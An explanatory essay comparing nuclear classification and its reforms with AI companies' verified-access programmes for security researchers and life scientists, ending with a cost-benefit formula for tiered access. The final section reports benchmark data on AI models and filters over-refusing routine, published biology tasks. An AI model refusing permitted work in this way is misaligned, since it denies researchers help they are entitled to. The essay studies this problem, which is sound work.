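A guide can list two facts as sensitive together, but the person applying it may see only one of them. Suppose Tomas, in the invented Cake Office, approves a report giving the amount of honey delivered to the bakery. A month later, another classifier approves one giving the number of cakes. Both have followed the guide, but anyone who reads both reports can work out how much honey goes into a cake.

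The Department of Energy (1999) warned of this possibility in its first report to Congress on wrongly released nuclear records, saying that separate pieces of information could help intelligence services that build up a picture from many sources. A selection of facts can also convey expert judgement. Thousands of published facts may be of little use to someone who doesn't know which ones matter, and a document that gathers the important ones supplies that knowledge.

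It is hard to decide where to stop classifying, since almost any fact could contribute to some larger picture. For National Security Information, Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation only if it reveals an additional connection that meets the usual classification standards and that the separate items do not reveal. This gives reviewers a definite test, but the test is hard to apply when the other items are in another agency's files or have not yet been written.

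### Private ideas and the *Progressive* case

Compiling information becomes a constitutional problem when a private author does it. The Congressional Research Service (2003) lists the Atomic Energy Act and patent secrecy among the federal controls on scientific information that private people produce. The best-known test of the Act's power over such information is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979).

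Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote an article about the hydrogen bomb and the secrecy surrounding it for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He had no security clearance and worked from published material, interviews and plant visits. When the magazine asked the Energy Department to check the material for accuracy, the department replied that it contained Restricted Data and should not be published. The editors refused to remove the data, and in March 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop publication.

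Government lawyers relied on two provisions of the Act. One makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation. The other lets the Attorney General ask a court to prevent a violation. The lawyers argued that the definition of Restricted Data covers information no matter who produces it. They also argued that the way the article combined facts could be secret even if Morland had taken every fact from a public source.

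The magazine's lawyers answered that Morland had used only open sources and that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of the press, almost never allows a court to block publication. They also argued that the Act was too vague and broad to apply to a magazine article. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

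Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which barred publication while the case continued. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but found that it contained important concepts that were not public and might help a medium-sized country develop a weapon faster. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were historical documents whose publication no statute had authorised a court to stop. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would restrict the magazine's freedom, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. The National Academies later identified a similar fear of irreversible mistakes as a cause of over-classification.

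The government's position weakened over the next few months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found mistakenly declassified reports with related information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, but Warren left the injunction in place. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's court statements had in effect confirmed parts of Morland's account. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, set out similar information in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government abandoned the case the next day.

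*The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The appeals court dismissed the case after hearing arguments, so no higher court ruled on whether Congress can make a private person's own conclusions secret. The injunction had delayed the article by about six months, but it had also drawn attention to the subject and given other people a reason to look for the same information.

### Secrets that are already public

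The "no comment" rule is meant to prevent what the Argonne scientists described. Some people told the National Academies' committee that it was pointless to keep weapon-design information classified once it was public. Others replied that experts might recognise the correct information in a mass of published claims when less skilled readers could not, and that the department should not help those readers by confirming it. The committee concluded that public availability should weigh heavily in declassification decisions but not settle them.

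Refusing to confirm a fact makes sense only if there is still some doubt about it. In the 1960s and 1970s, four Secretaries of Defense publicly reported the size of the US missile force, including 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 656 missiles on submarines. *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr, 2006) showed that Pentagon and Energy Department reviewers were blacking these numbers out of Cold War documents. They had even removed figures from tables that one of the secretaries had published in an unclassified report to Congress, and readers could compare the old and new copies. Since the government had already announced the numbers itself, it is hard to see what the deletions protected.

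Secrecy about where the United States kept nuclear weapons abroad is easier to justify. In its 1999 report, the Department of Energy warned that revealing such deployments could violate international agreements and damage relations with other countries. But the United States was also withholding information about arrangements with Canada that the Canadian government had already declassified. Past deployments in Italy, Turkey, the Netherlands and Belgium were still officially secret nearly a decade later, according to *7,00 Warheads in NATO's Forces* (2015), a post on Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog. The Archive, a private research group, had repeatedly asked the government to review major studies of weapons kept overseas.

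### The search for released nuclear data

Officials had mistakenly released other records besides the reports on the shelves at Los Alamos. In 1995 President Clinton ordered the automatic declassification of most historical records more than 25 years old. Nuclear data was exempt, but reviewers at other agencies did not always recognise it. In 1998 Congress passed the first of the Kyl-Lott amendments, which required the Energy Department to search the released files for nuclear information and prevent further mistakes. Under the current U.S. Code, records still need a page-by-page review unless they are judged "highly unlikely" to contain such data.

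The department's first report covered about 948,000 pages. Reviewers had found documents totalling about 14,890 pages in files that other agencies had already opened to the public, and had caught another 22,500 pages before release. Some of the documents contained weapon-design information from old nuclear tests. The department found compelling evidence in only one case that someone had obtained and used information from the documents. In that case, a researcher used information about the deployment of weapons in a foreign country in the early 1950s. The other releases may still have done harm, because a foreign agent could have copied a page without leaving evidence.

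The search then grew very large. *Results of DoE reviews at NARA* (2001), a mailing-list post summarising a *Washington Post* article, reported that by May 2001 contractors had sampled about 200 million pages, looked more closely at about 107 million and set aside about 30 million to read page by page. When the Department of Energy (2000) submitted an expanded plan for these reviews, the Federation of American Scientists predicted that the plan would sharply reduce or even end the automatic declassification of historical records.

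By August 2006 the department had spent nearly $22 million on the review of 204 million pages. It had found 2,766 documents with classified nuclear information and withdrawn 6,640 pages, apparently a narrower count than the first report's. Aftergood (2006), in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*, quoted Burr's calculation that each document had cost almost $8,000 to find, although the review cost only about nine cents a page. Most of the withdrawn pages held Formerly Restricted Data, which includes past numbers and locations of weapons, rather than design information.

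The results varied greatly from one batch of records to another:

| Department report | Pages examined | Classified pages found | Roughly one page in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty-first | More than 2.5 million | 9 | 280,000 |
| Twenty-second | More than 465,000 | 736 | 630 |
| Twenty-fifth | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 3,400 |

The nine pages concerned nuclear technologies from the 1940s and 1950s. To remove them, the Department of Energy withdrew seven reels of microfilm that also held 2,100 pages of non-sensitive material, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Department of Energy Finds 9 Needles in Declassified Haystack*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) called this error rate vanishingly small and criticised the department for trying to avoid every risk, however outdated or harmless the information.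 Later figures, including those in the department's twenty-fifth report, weaken the suggestion that almost nothing was left to find. They fit better with the view of Burr, who thought it understandable to retrieve weapon-design information but wanted guidelines that concentrated the search on sensitive material.

Other agencies were also removing records from the National Archives. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) counted at least 25,315 withdrawn records and examined a sample of 1,353. It concluded that 64% of the sample clearly deserved classification, 24% did not and 12% were questionable. The audit excluded the nuclear data that the Energy Department had withdrawn, so these rates don't apply to that data, but they show how often officials can make mistakes when they try to recover secrets. Withdrawing a record could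 sometimes increase the damage by drawing attention to it. The Central Intelligence Agency had tried to avoid this in one collection by also removing many unclassified records, to hide which ones contained the secrets.

### "High fences around narrow areas"

The National Academies' committee proposed "high fences around narrow areas" as a general remedy. The department would strictly guard a small, sharply defined body of information and reduce or end classification elsewhere. Congress had reasoned similarly in 1994, when it set up a commission on government secrecy under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Congress expected that agencies could protect real secrets better if they classified less.

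To keep the areas narrow, the committee wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Information would be unclassified unless someone could identify a reason to protect it and show that the harm from release clearly outweighed the benefits of openness and the cost of secrecy. The committee also proposed a board of outside experts with security clearances to advise on the rules and publicly recommend releases. It admitted that the right boundary around weapon-design and production information was hard to define. The proposal is easier to apply to old missile numbers than to an early design that might still help someone build a weapon.

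In 1995 the Department of Energy asked Albert Narath to lead a Fundamental Classification Policy Review. The group included Defense Department experts and heard views from outside the government. It had a year to decide which information still needed protection and which the public should have. Its work led to proposals to release whole topics, but many of them needed the agreement of other agencies. For instance, the Department of Energy could not publish the explosive power of nuclear tests after 1962 without the Defense Department's consent, which it had not obtained by the time of the National Academies' report.

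In August 1997 an outside panel under Richard Meserve urged the Secretary of Energy to carry out the review's recommendations. The panel wanted the department to revise its guides promptly wherever agencies had already agreed to a release (Meserve, 1997). It also wanted Congress to end the "born secret" rule by amending the Atomic Energy Act so that nuclear information would become classified only when the government deliberately classified it.

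The Moynihan Commission had published its report earlier that year. In the Department of Energy's *Responsible Openness*, Meserve's panel praised it for urging a systematic rethinking of secrecy across the government. Members of both parties then introduced a bill that would have given the rules for classifying national security information a basis in statute for the first time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy* describes. Congress did not pass it, and presidents still set those rules by executive order.

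The department adopted the parts of the remedy it could carry out alone. In 1997 it issued Part 1045, the regulation against abuses of nuclear classification that the National Academies had wanted. Under the current version, significant doubt about new information also counts in favour of release, which shifts some of the burden of proof. But the Atomic Energy Act still makes nuclear information secret by definition. The category Formerly Restricted Data also remains, although the committee had recommended abolishing it and treating whatever still needed protection as National Security Information.

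## The access programmes AI companies run now

AI companies vet their users without the backing of a law like the Atomic Energy Act. Each company writes its own rules, decides who meets them and can change them at short notice. Anthropic and OpenAI both run access programmes in which they check who a user is and loosen some safeguards for those they accept. They divide these programmes by field, so a security expert and a virologist apply separately and get different kinds of access.

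The terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* are the most useful to study closely because they specify the evidence, user limits and waiting times for each kind of applicant. Until October 2026 the programme had one level of access and covered only the company's Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, and each includes recent versions of Claude Mythos, the company's most capable model for security work.

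### How Fable and Mythos differ

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 still describes Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as "two configurations" of one model. Fable is on general sale, but people can use Mythos directly only through an access programme. When Anthropic launched version 5 in June 2026, it charged the same price for both, so verified users did not pay extra for Mythos's looser safeguards.

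Most Fable users rarely notice how it differs from Mythos. Anthropic tells them whenever a filter switches their request to an Opus model, but it reported at the June launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. In those sessions, Fable's performance was effectively the same as Mythos's.

The safeguards still appear to reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models carry out programming tasks on their own, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The filters were running during Fable's test and passed some security-related tasks to the older Opus 4.8, which Anthropic thinks probably lowered Fable's score. Because the test is meant to measure programming, the safeguards seem to hinder some people who are not trying to attack anything.

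The company also moves the boundary between the two configurations. With version 5.1, it began to let Fable users search for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. Fable still won't develop exploits, which are working code that takes advantage of such flaws. Those requests go to an Opus model, as do requests for penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and for finding flaws in compiled programs when the source code isn't available. Anthropic expected these changes to reduce security filter interventions per session by about 60% in Claude Code, its programming tool. A programmer who only wants to find and fix flaws in their own source code may therefore no longer need a credential.

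Mythos also has safeguards, which vary by access programme. Members of the cybersecurity programme get looser cybersecurity filters, but the biology filters stay on. In June Anthropic planned to give biologists the model with the biology and chemistry filters removed and the cybersecurity filters in place. As with the compartments for nuclear weapons data, approval in one area does not extend to the others.

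### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the first Mythos model only to organisations it had chosen. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that 11 partners would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in important software. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Members could examine their own systems and open-source code, and the expected work included penetration testing.

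Anthropic chose members mainly for the importance of the systems they looked after. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. (Tokens are the short pieces of text AI companies use to measure usage.) Partners agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

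The group grew quickly. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that about 150 organisations were joining the original 50 or so, and that each had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. For later expansions, Anthropic prioritised providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers, in the United States and abroad.

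A selection like this can give a few important defenders a powerful tool within weeks, but it works less well for a capable researcher the company has never heard of. In June Anthropic said it wanted a programme to which security organisations could apply "in a more systematic manner", and the October tiers are the result.

Existing Glasswing members are moving into the Specialized tier, the highest of the three, which is harder for new applicants to enter. A power company that applies today does not qualify for it just because it runs critical infrastructure, and Anthropic says the lowest tier suits most such companies. Some Glasswing members may therefore have broader access than a new applicant with the same job would get.

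### The three cybersecurity tiers

Anyone can use the generally available models for ordinary secure programming, such as reviewing code, fixing known problems and sorting through security alerts, without joining the programme. The programme is for people whose legitimate work the filters block, and it is open only to paying customers.

Defense Access, the lowest tier, covers work such as responding to a break-in, analysing malicious software, building systems that detect attacks and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Organisations can apply, as can individuals such as independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software and people who report flaws for rewards. Organisations have no default limit on users, but an individual's approval covers only that person.

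Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with permission. A red team imitates real attackers to test an organisation's defences. This tier adds penetration testing, offensive tools and exploit development, and an organisation can give it to up to 75 people.

Specialized Access allows up to 25 people to do this kind of testing on critical systems, such as those that run aircraft, power grids or transfers between banks. It also covers research into the most severe attack techniques. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and must list the activities that the Red Team tier blocks. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government.

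Specialized Access comes closest to the need-to-know rule for nuclear secrets, because applicants must justify both the task and the people involved. The two lower tiers depend more on what kind of organisation or person is applying. Once accepted, a member can use the model for any work the tier allows.

Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it stops working. Every tier also prohibits any request that states a malicious purpose, though a careful attacker would presumably not state one. Anthropic warns that the filters may still block some permitted work while it refines them.

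#### What applicants must show

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a physical government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and how they will use Claude. The company lists no required professional qualifications for this tier, so approval depends largely on a verified identity and the applicant's own account of the work.

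Organisations must also attest that they protect their accounts. For Defense Access, staff must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The organisation must replace its API keys, the codes that let software connect to the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the tier will require a form of authentication that resists fake login pages and will no longer accept long-lived keys. These rules make it harder for someone else to steal an honest applicant's access, but they do little to show whether an applicant is honest.

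For Red Team Access, an organisation must also attest to background checks on staff, accounts on the company's own email domain, devices that it controls, and restrictions on outgoing network connections. Specialized Access adds a single sign-on system and malware protection. The applicant runs the background checks and tells Anthropic that it has done so, whereas in the nuclear system the government investigates a person before granting a clearance.

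The evidence of skill for the Red Team tier depends on the applicant:

- A company's in-house team must prove that the company has a serious security programme, for example with a current certificate or a paid reward scheme for reported flaws that has run for at least a year. It gives the team's name, leader and approximate size, and shows its experience through professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report.
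- A testing firm needs one recognised mark of standing. This can be an accreditation, full membership of an international forum of security response teams, or recent credit for a flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
- A smaller firm without such a mark must have been registered for at least a year. It needs public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and a redacted document or client reference from the past 12 months.
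- A government team supplies the same details and evidence of experience as an in-house team, but does not have to document a wider security programme.

In-house and government teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test beforehand. This is one of the more useful requirements, because the owner's permission is often what separates a penetration test from a crime. But the confirmation covers the team's general practice, and does not mean that Anthropic sees each permission before the model helps.

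Anthropic prefers evidence it can check without relying on the applicant, such as a public register or a page kept by the body that issued a certificate. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence has to match the organisation or person under review, so applicants can't use a colleague's or a parent company's credentials without further explanation.

#### Waiting and reapplying

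Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants for a higher tier who already qualify for a lower one can use the lower tier while they wait.

Applicants cannot edit an application after submitting it. A rejected applicant can reapply to the same company after seven days, ideally with better evidence, and can keep using the generally available models. Reapplying can be much quicker than challenging a nuclear classification decision, but there is no appeal to more senior officials like the one in the Energy Department's rules.

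#### Monitoring

Anthropic keeps records of what members do so that it can look for misuse. Since June 2026 it has by default kept all traffic on Fable, Mythos and similarly capable models for 30 days. The company says it will not train models on these records, that it logs every time an employee views them, and that it then deletes them in almost all cases. Anthropic wants the records partly because some attacks are spread over many requests, a problem much like the one compilation poses for reviewers of nuclear documents.

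Some organisations are exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos, and the exemption covers their internal work under the cybersecurity programme. Anthropic is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data on cloud servers that the customer controls. By default, the customer's staff rather than Anthropic's carry out any human review. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers in fields such as banking and health care, where organisations often have good reasons to keep their data to themselves.

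This arrangement protects privacy, but it makes the customer, rather than Anthropic, responsible for reviewing use. A bank's security department may be better placed than Anthropic to recognise unusual behaviour by an employee. But it may also be less willing to report a senior colleague, and it can't compare that person's requests with those of other customers. Automatic filters can still run alongside the customer's review.

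The programme's dependence on human review limits where people can use it. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which businesses rent AI models, does not yet support human review of automated safety warnings, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations with a retention exemption.

#### Controlling and withdrawing access

For most large customers, an administrator must assign the looser safeguards to a particular role or workspace (a separate area within the organisation's account) after the application is approved. For the two higher tiers, the administrator can add only members of the team named in the application. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the user limit. If the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until the number comes down.

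Anthropic advises customers to give Specialized Access only to the small group whose work the Red Team tier still blocks, to give Defense Access to other staff who do security work, and to leave everyone else with the normal safeguards. This amounts to a need-to-know rule that the customer applies. Customers on the Team subscription plan can't follow the advice because approval automatically covers all their users.

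The company may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Members can also lose access when a model is suspended for everyone. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the June launch and later restored access to them.

#### Work for customers

Membership normally covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and independent research that ends in a report to the software's maker. A security firm needs further approval to use its access for clients, and must apply separately for each service or product. Without this rule, a verified firm could pass the model's help to people nobody had checked.

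Anthropic currently accepts applications from organisations that want to serve clients in either of two ways. In a managed service, the organisation's staff use the model and review the results, and the client receives only the finished work. In a constrained product, clients use defensive software built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let clients write their own requests are not yet eligible. An organisation that serves clients without approval can lose its membership.

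The company uses a similar approach in Claude Security, its own product for scanning code and suggesting repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Mythos 5 was available in the product, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later upgrade. This lets people benefit from Mythos without having it answer whatever they ask. It is close to Shevlane's idea of structured access, though it suits tasks with a predictable result better than open-ended research.

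### Access for life scientists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives accepted professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development. In June the company spoke of removing the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers. By September it described safeguards suited to professional work, with all the others still in place. The later plan is more cautious because it changes what the biology filter allows instead of removing the filter.

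The first participants joined in partnership with the US government. In early September only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic planned to extend access to other domestic and international partners. On 17 September 2026 the company publicly introduced the programme with two kinds of grant, Standard Use and High-risk Use. The names suggest that approval for ordinary research does not automatically bring help with the most dangerous work. That would be sensible, because a chemist designing a cancer drug and a virologist studying a dangerous pathogen need different answers.

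Scientists outside the programme can get financial help more easily than looser safeguards. Anthropic sells a discounted team plan to academic and non-profit laboratories after verifying that the applicant is a principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a laboratory) or equivalent, who can then add others in the group. Any researcher can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits for a project. Anthropic treats both offers as ways to pay for more use. Being verified for the discounted plan does not give a professor access to Mythos.

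OpenAI's first such programme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, offers a less restricted version of the company's services to select institutions that already have service agreements with it. Before accepting an institution, OpenAI considers signs of good governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls. It describes its approach as conservative and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

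The service agreement probably does more than arrange payment. It gives OpenAI a known legal partner that has something to lose if an employee misuses the model. It also excludes scientists who have a personal subscription but no suitable employer, however well qualified they are. Anthropic's lowest cybersecurity tier accepts individuals, but mistakes there may be easier to contain than in biology, where a single successful misuse could cause a disaster.

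Only organisations that OpenAI accepts can use GPT-Rosalind, its specialised system, whereas a scientist whom Anthropic turns down can still use Fable for everything its filters allow. Developers of tools against pandemics can get sponsored access through a related OpenAI programme, Rosalind Biodefense. OpenAI runs a separate programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for security work.

### The programmes side by side

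| Programme | Who can get in | Main checks | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business details, description of work, account security | Help with defensive security work |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of skill, attested background checks, stronger account security | Authorised attacks and exploit development |
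| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, proof that the lower tier is insufficient | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Anthropic: Project Glasswing, before the October tiers | About 200 organisations that Anthropic selected | Importance of their systems, Anthropic's security criteria | Mythos for securing critical software |
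| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Vetting as a life-science professional | Mythos with safeguards for professional research |
| OpenAI: Life Science Research Special Access | Select institutions with service agreements | Governance, biosafety and security controls | Less restricted versions of OpenAI's services |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations | Whether the organisation is eligible | A specialised life-science system |
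| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Developers of pandemic-preparedness tools, US federal agencies | Vetting of developers | Sponsored or early access to GPT-Rosalind |

The programmes in the table serve security professionals and life scientists. An arms-control analyst who studies nuclear weapons has no obvious place to apply. A member of a government red team can apply through that team, but Anthropic asks for the team's name and proof of its experience, and does not list a security clearance as evidence. An official who has passed a long government investigation may therefore have no direct way to use that fact, while someone with a passport and a plausible account of open-source work may get Defense Access in two days. The two cases are not fully comparable, because the help that Defense Access unlocks is much less dangerous than what a cleared official might want.

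### A university laboratory applies

Suppose a university laboratory that studies the security of hospital equipment buys second-hand drug pumps. Its researchers look for flaws in the pumps' software and report them to the manufacturers. The manufacturers don't publish their source code, so the researchers have to work with the compiled programs. When they ask Fable for help with these programs, its filters pass the requests to an Opus model. The filters also do this when a student asks for an exploit to show a manufacturer that doubts a flaw that it is real.

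The laboratory already has the discounted plan for scientists. Ruth qualified for it by proving that she was a principal investigator, which confirmed her university post but not her work in security. She now applies to the Cyber Verification Program as an organisation, because Anthropic counts a university as one. As the owner of the laboratory's account, she submits one application for everyone. She supplies the university's legal details and her own identity document, describes the research, and attests that the group uses multi-factor authentication and meets the rule on API keys.

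If the plan follows the usual rules for Team subscriptions, Defense Access is the highest tier she can request. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Once it approves her, the looser safeguards apply to everyone on the plan, including the assistant who uses Claude only to order supplies. The researchers can now get more help checking whether a flaw is real, but they still can't count on help with a full exploit, which belongs to the Red Team tier. This limit is awkward for them because exploiting a flaw is often the most convincing way to show that it matters.

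#### Moving to the Red Team tier

Ruth decides to apply for Red Team Access. She first needs an account on Claude Enterprise or the developer platform, and her existing approval does not carry over to it. She then has to choose which type of applicant to apply as. Her laboratory is closest to an in-house red team, although it doesn't test the university's own defences. It is neither a testing firm nor a government team. Anthropic warns that matching a description does not guarantee approval.

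Some of the evidence is easy to find. The group's published papers and conference talks count as public proof of its experience, so the students don't need professional certificates. The university's computing department has a current security certificate. The university owns the pumps, so Ruth can arrange for someone with authority over them to approve each test in advance.

The working conditions are harder to meet. Ruth's students use their own laptops, but the tier requires devices that the organisation controls. The university has never run background checks on doctoral students, and some of the students object to them. Ruth could leave those students out of the team, buy laptops for the others and ask the university to start running checks. A commercial security firm would probably already have all of this in place, so meeting the same rules costs a small academic group more.

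The review is supposed to take two weeks but takes longer. In the meantime, Anthropic gives the new account Defense Access, for which it clearly qualifies. Once the higher tier is approved, the account's administrator creates a workspace for the eight people on the named team and turns off API keys there, as the tier requires. The university's five administrators also count as users, so the total is 13, below the limit of 75.

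#### What the approval does not cover

A nearby hospital offers to pay the laboratory to test its pumps. Because this is work for a customer, Ruth needs another approval, this time to run a managed service. She has to explain how the service will run and who will operate the model, and name a security contact and a senior officer who will sign off on it. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The hospital may receive the report but not a login to the model.

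One of the students then proposes a project on the systems that control power grids. The Red Team tier may be too low for this, and an application for Specialized Access would almost certainly fail because the laboratory has no permission from a grid operator. The student could still do defensive research within the group's existing tiers.

Finally, a virologist from the next building asks to use the laboratory's access for a vaccine project. Ruth can't add her, because the virologist is not on the named team. Adding her wouldn't help anyway, since the biology filters are as strict in Ruth's workspace as for any other user. The virologist has to apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program for her own work, with her own evidence.

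## The case for giving verified users more help

Supporters of tiered access think companies could reduce both over-refusals and under-refusals if they knew more about their users. Based on this argument, Wybitul designed an access system that refuses ambiguous requests by default and lets users unlock particular kinds of knowledge through verification.

### Wybitul's framework

A company would start by working with experts to sort sensitive topics by field and risk. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is low-risk, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR are moderate-risk, and details of viral surface proteins are high-risk. Experts could build on biosafety levels, which rank organisms by the precautions a laboratory needs. Because these levels apply to whole organisms, the experts would have to break each subject into smaller pieces of knowledge and judge how often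 each piece is used for harmless and harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some precedent, since it lists the precursors of dangerous chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves.

The company would then decide what check, if any, each category requires. Anyone could read the low-risk material, users would have to pass an identity check to read the moderate-risk material, and the high-risk material would require something like a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens.

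The system also has to recognise which category an answer belongs to. Wybitul considers three ways to do this. A company could train a separate model for each group of users. This is secure because the restricted knowledge is absent, but the company might have to maintain dozens of models. It could also concentrate each field's knowledge in a module that only runs for authorised users, though nobody has tested this for access control. Or it could use safety filters, which already exist but may miss restricted content if they are less capable than the model they monitor.

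When a user lacks the right credential, the system could refuse and explain which check would give them access to the answer. If it is unsure about the category, it could answer but keep more detailed records and send the answer for extra review.

Wybitul argues that verification can be a pure improvement when models refuse legitimate requests. If the company asks for verification only where the model would otherwise have refused, a scientist can either prove who they are or accept the refusal, and nobody loses help they have now. Safety need not suffer either, provided the checks deter nearly all attackers.

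An attacker can learn something dangerous through a series of questions that each seem innocent. To prevent such under-refusals, the company has to put some freely available answers behind a check, so honest users lose access to some help until they verify themselves. Wybitul estimated how many requests this might affect by searching the topics of a million conversations with Claude for words related to pathogen biology. Even a crude system that required verification for every match would affect only 0.85% of requests.

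That figure understates the burden on the people affected. Most Claude users never ask about pathogens, while a virologist might run into the check all day. The sample also came from Claude's free and Pro plans, so it left out companies and laboratories that connect their own software to the model. Still, a virologist would have to verify only once, and the great majority of users would notice nothing.

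Wybitul acknowledges that linking real names to requests creates a risk of surveillance, and that some countries don't issue the certificates a company might ask for. Researchers in those countries would need manual approval.

### When help does more good than harm

A simple condition captures the trade-off behind all these proposals. A company should help a group of users when

(1 − p) × B > p × H

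Here p is the share of the group who are malicious. B is the benefit from helping one legitimate user, including benefits to other people, such as patients who receive a new vaccine. H is the expected uplift from helping one malicious user, meaning the harm beyond what that user would have caused without help. The left side is the average benefit per member of the group, and the right side is the average harm.

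As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company is deciding whether to offer detailed help in some area of virology. Each legitimate user would gain $20,000 a year from it. The help would also raise each malicious user's chance of causing a $10 billion disaster by one in 1,000, so H, the expected harm per malicious user, is $10 million.

| Who gets help | p | H | Average benefit | Average harm | Result |
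|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 in 100 | $10 million | $19,800 | $100,000 | Refuse |
| Verified users | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $19,980 | $10,000 | Help |
| Verified users, with a worse possible disaster | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $19,980 | $10 million | Refuse |

The first two rows show the case for tiered access, because the same answers become worth giving when the share of attackers is lower. In the third row, the disaster would cost $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, and the same vetting is far from sufficient. Expected benefit and expected harm balance when p, the share of attackers, equals B ÷ (B + H), which in the third row is about one in 500,000. A programme with a few thousand members could not show from its own record that its share of attackers was that low.

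A very large harm from misuse (H) can outweigh a very small probability of misuse (p). Anthropic's advice that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could misuse them makes sense if H is at least about a million times the benefit to a legitimate user (B). The same comparison explains why supporters of tiered access can agree to block help with weaponisation for everyone, since B is close to zero for that kind of help.

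Besides vetting, companies can try to satisfy the condition by choosing users whose work protects many other people, which raises B, or by monitoring users and cutting off anyone who misuses the model, which lowers H. These quantities are hard to estimate, and people who agree on the formula can still disagree by a factor of a thousand about H.

### How often models refuse legitimate work

Verified users benefit from a special tier mainly when ordinary models don't answer their questions, which is often the case in biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them. The tests included 61 routine tasks based on published research, such as designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of these 61 tasks.

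The AI systems tested refused between 1% and 62% of 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Company filters, which react largely to wording, caused most of the refusals before the models could reason about the requests. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that a public assistant and a restricted platform for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard.

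They also caution that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so an ideal system might refuse some of them. But the methods come from published papers, so a model that refuses to help with them is stricter than the journals that published them.

Scientists' access also depends heavily on which company's model they use. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 questions about protein design, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The questions came in sets of three that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. Grok 4.20 was the best at separating the risky questions from the harmless ones but ranked seventh for refusals overall, so a model that refuses a lot isn't necessarily good at telling them apart. Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal can stop an automated research process, whereas a human could carry on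 without the answer.

Both studies support better filters as well as credentials. If a model refuses harmless questions about human proteins, the company should fix the filter for everyone rather than make scientists prove who they are. *BioTIER* (2026), another benchmark, describes the aim as refusing dangerous information without over-censoring useful science. Credentials matter most for the dual-use questions that remain once the filters are fixed.

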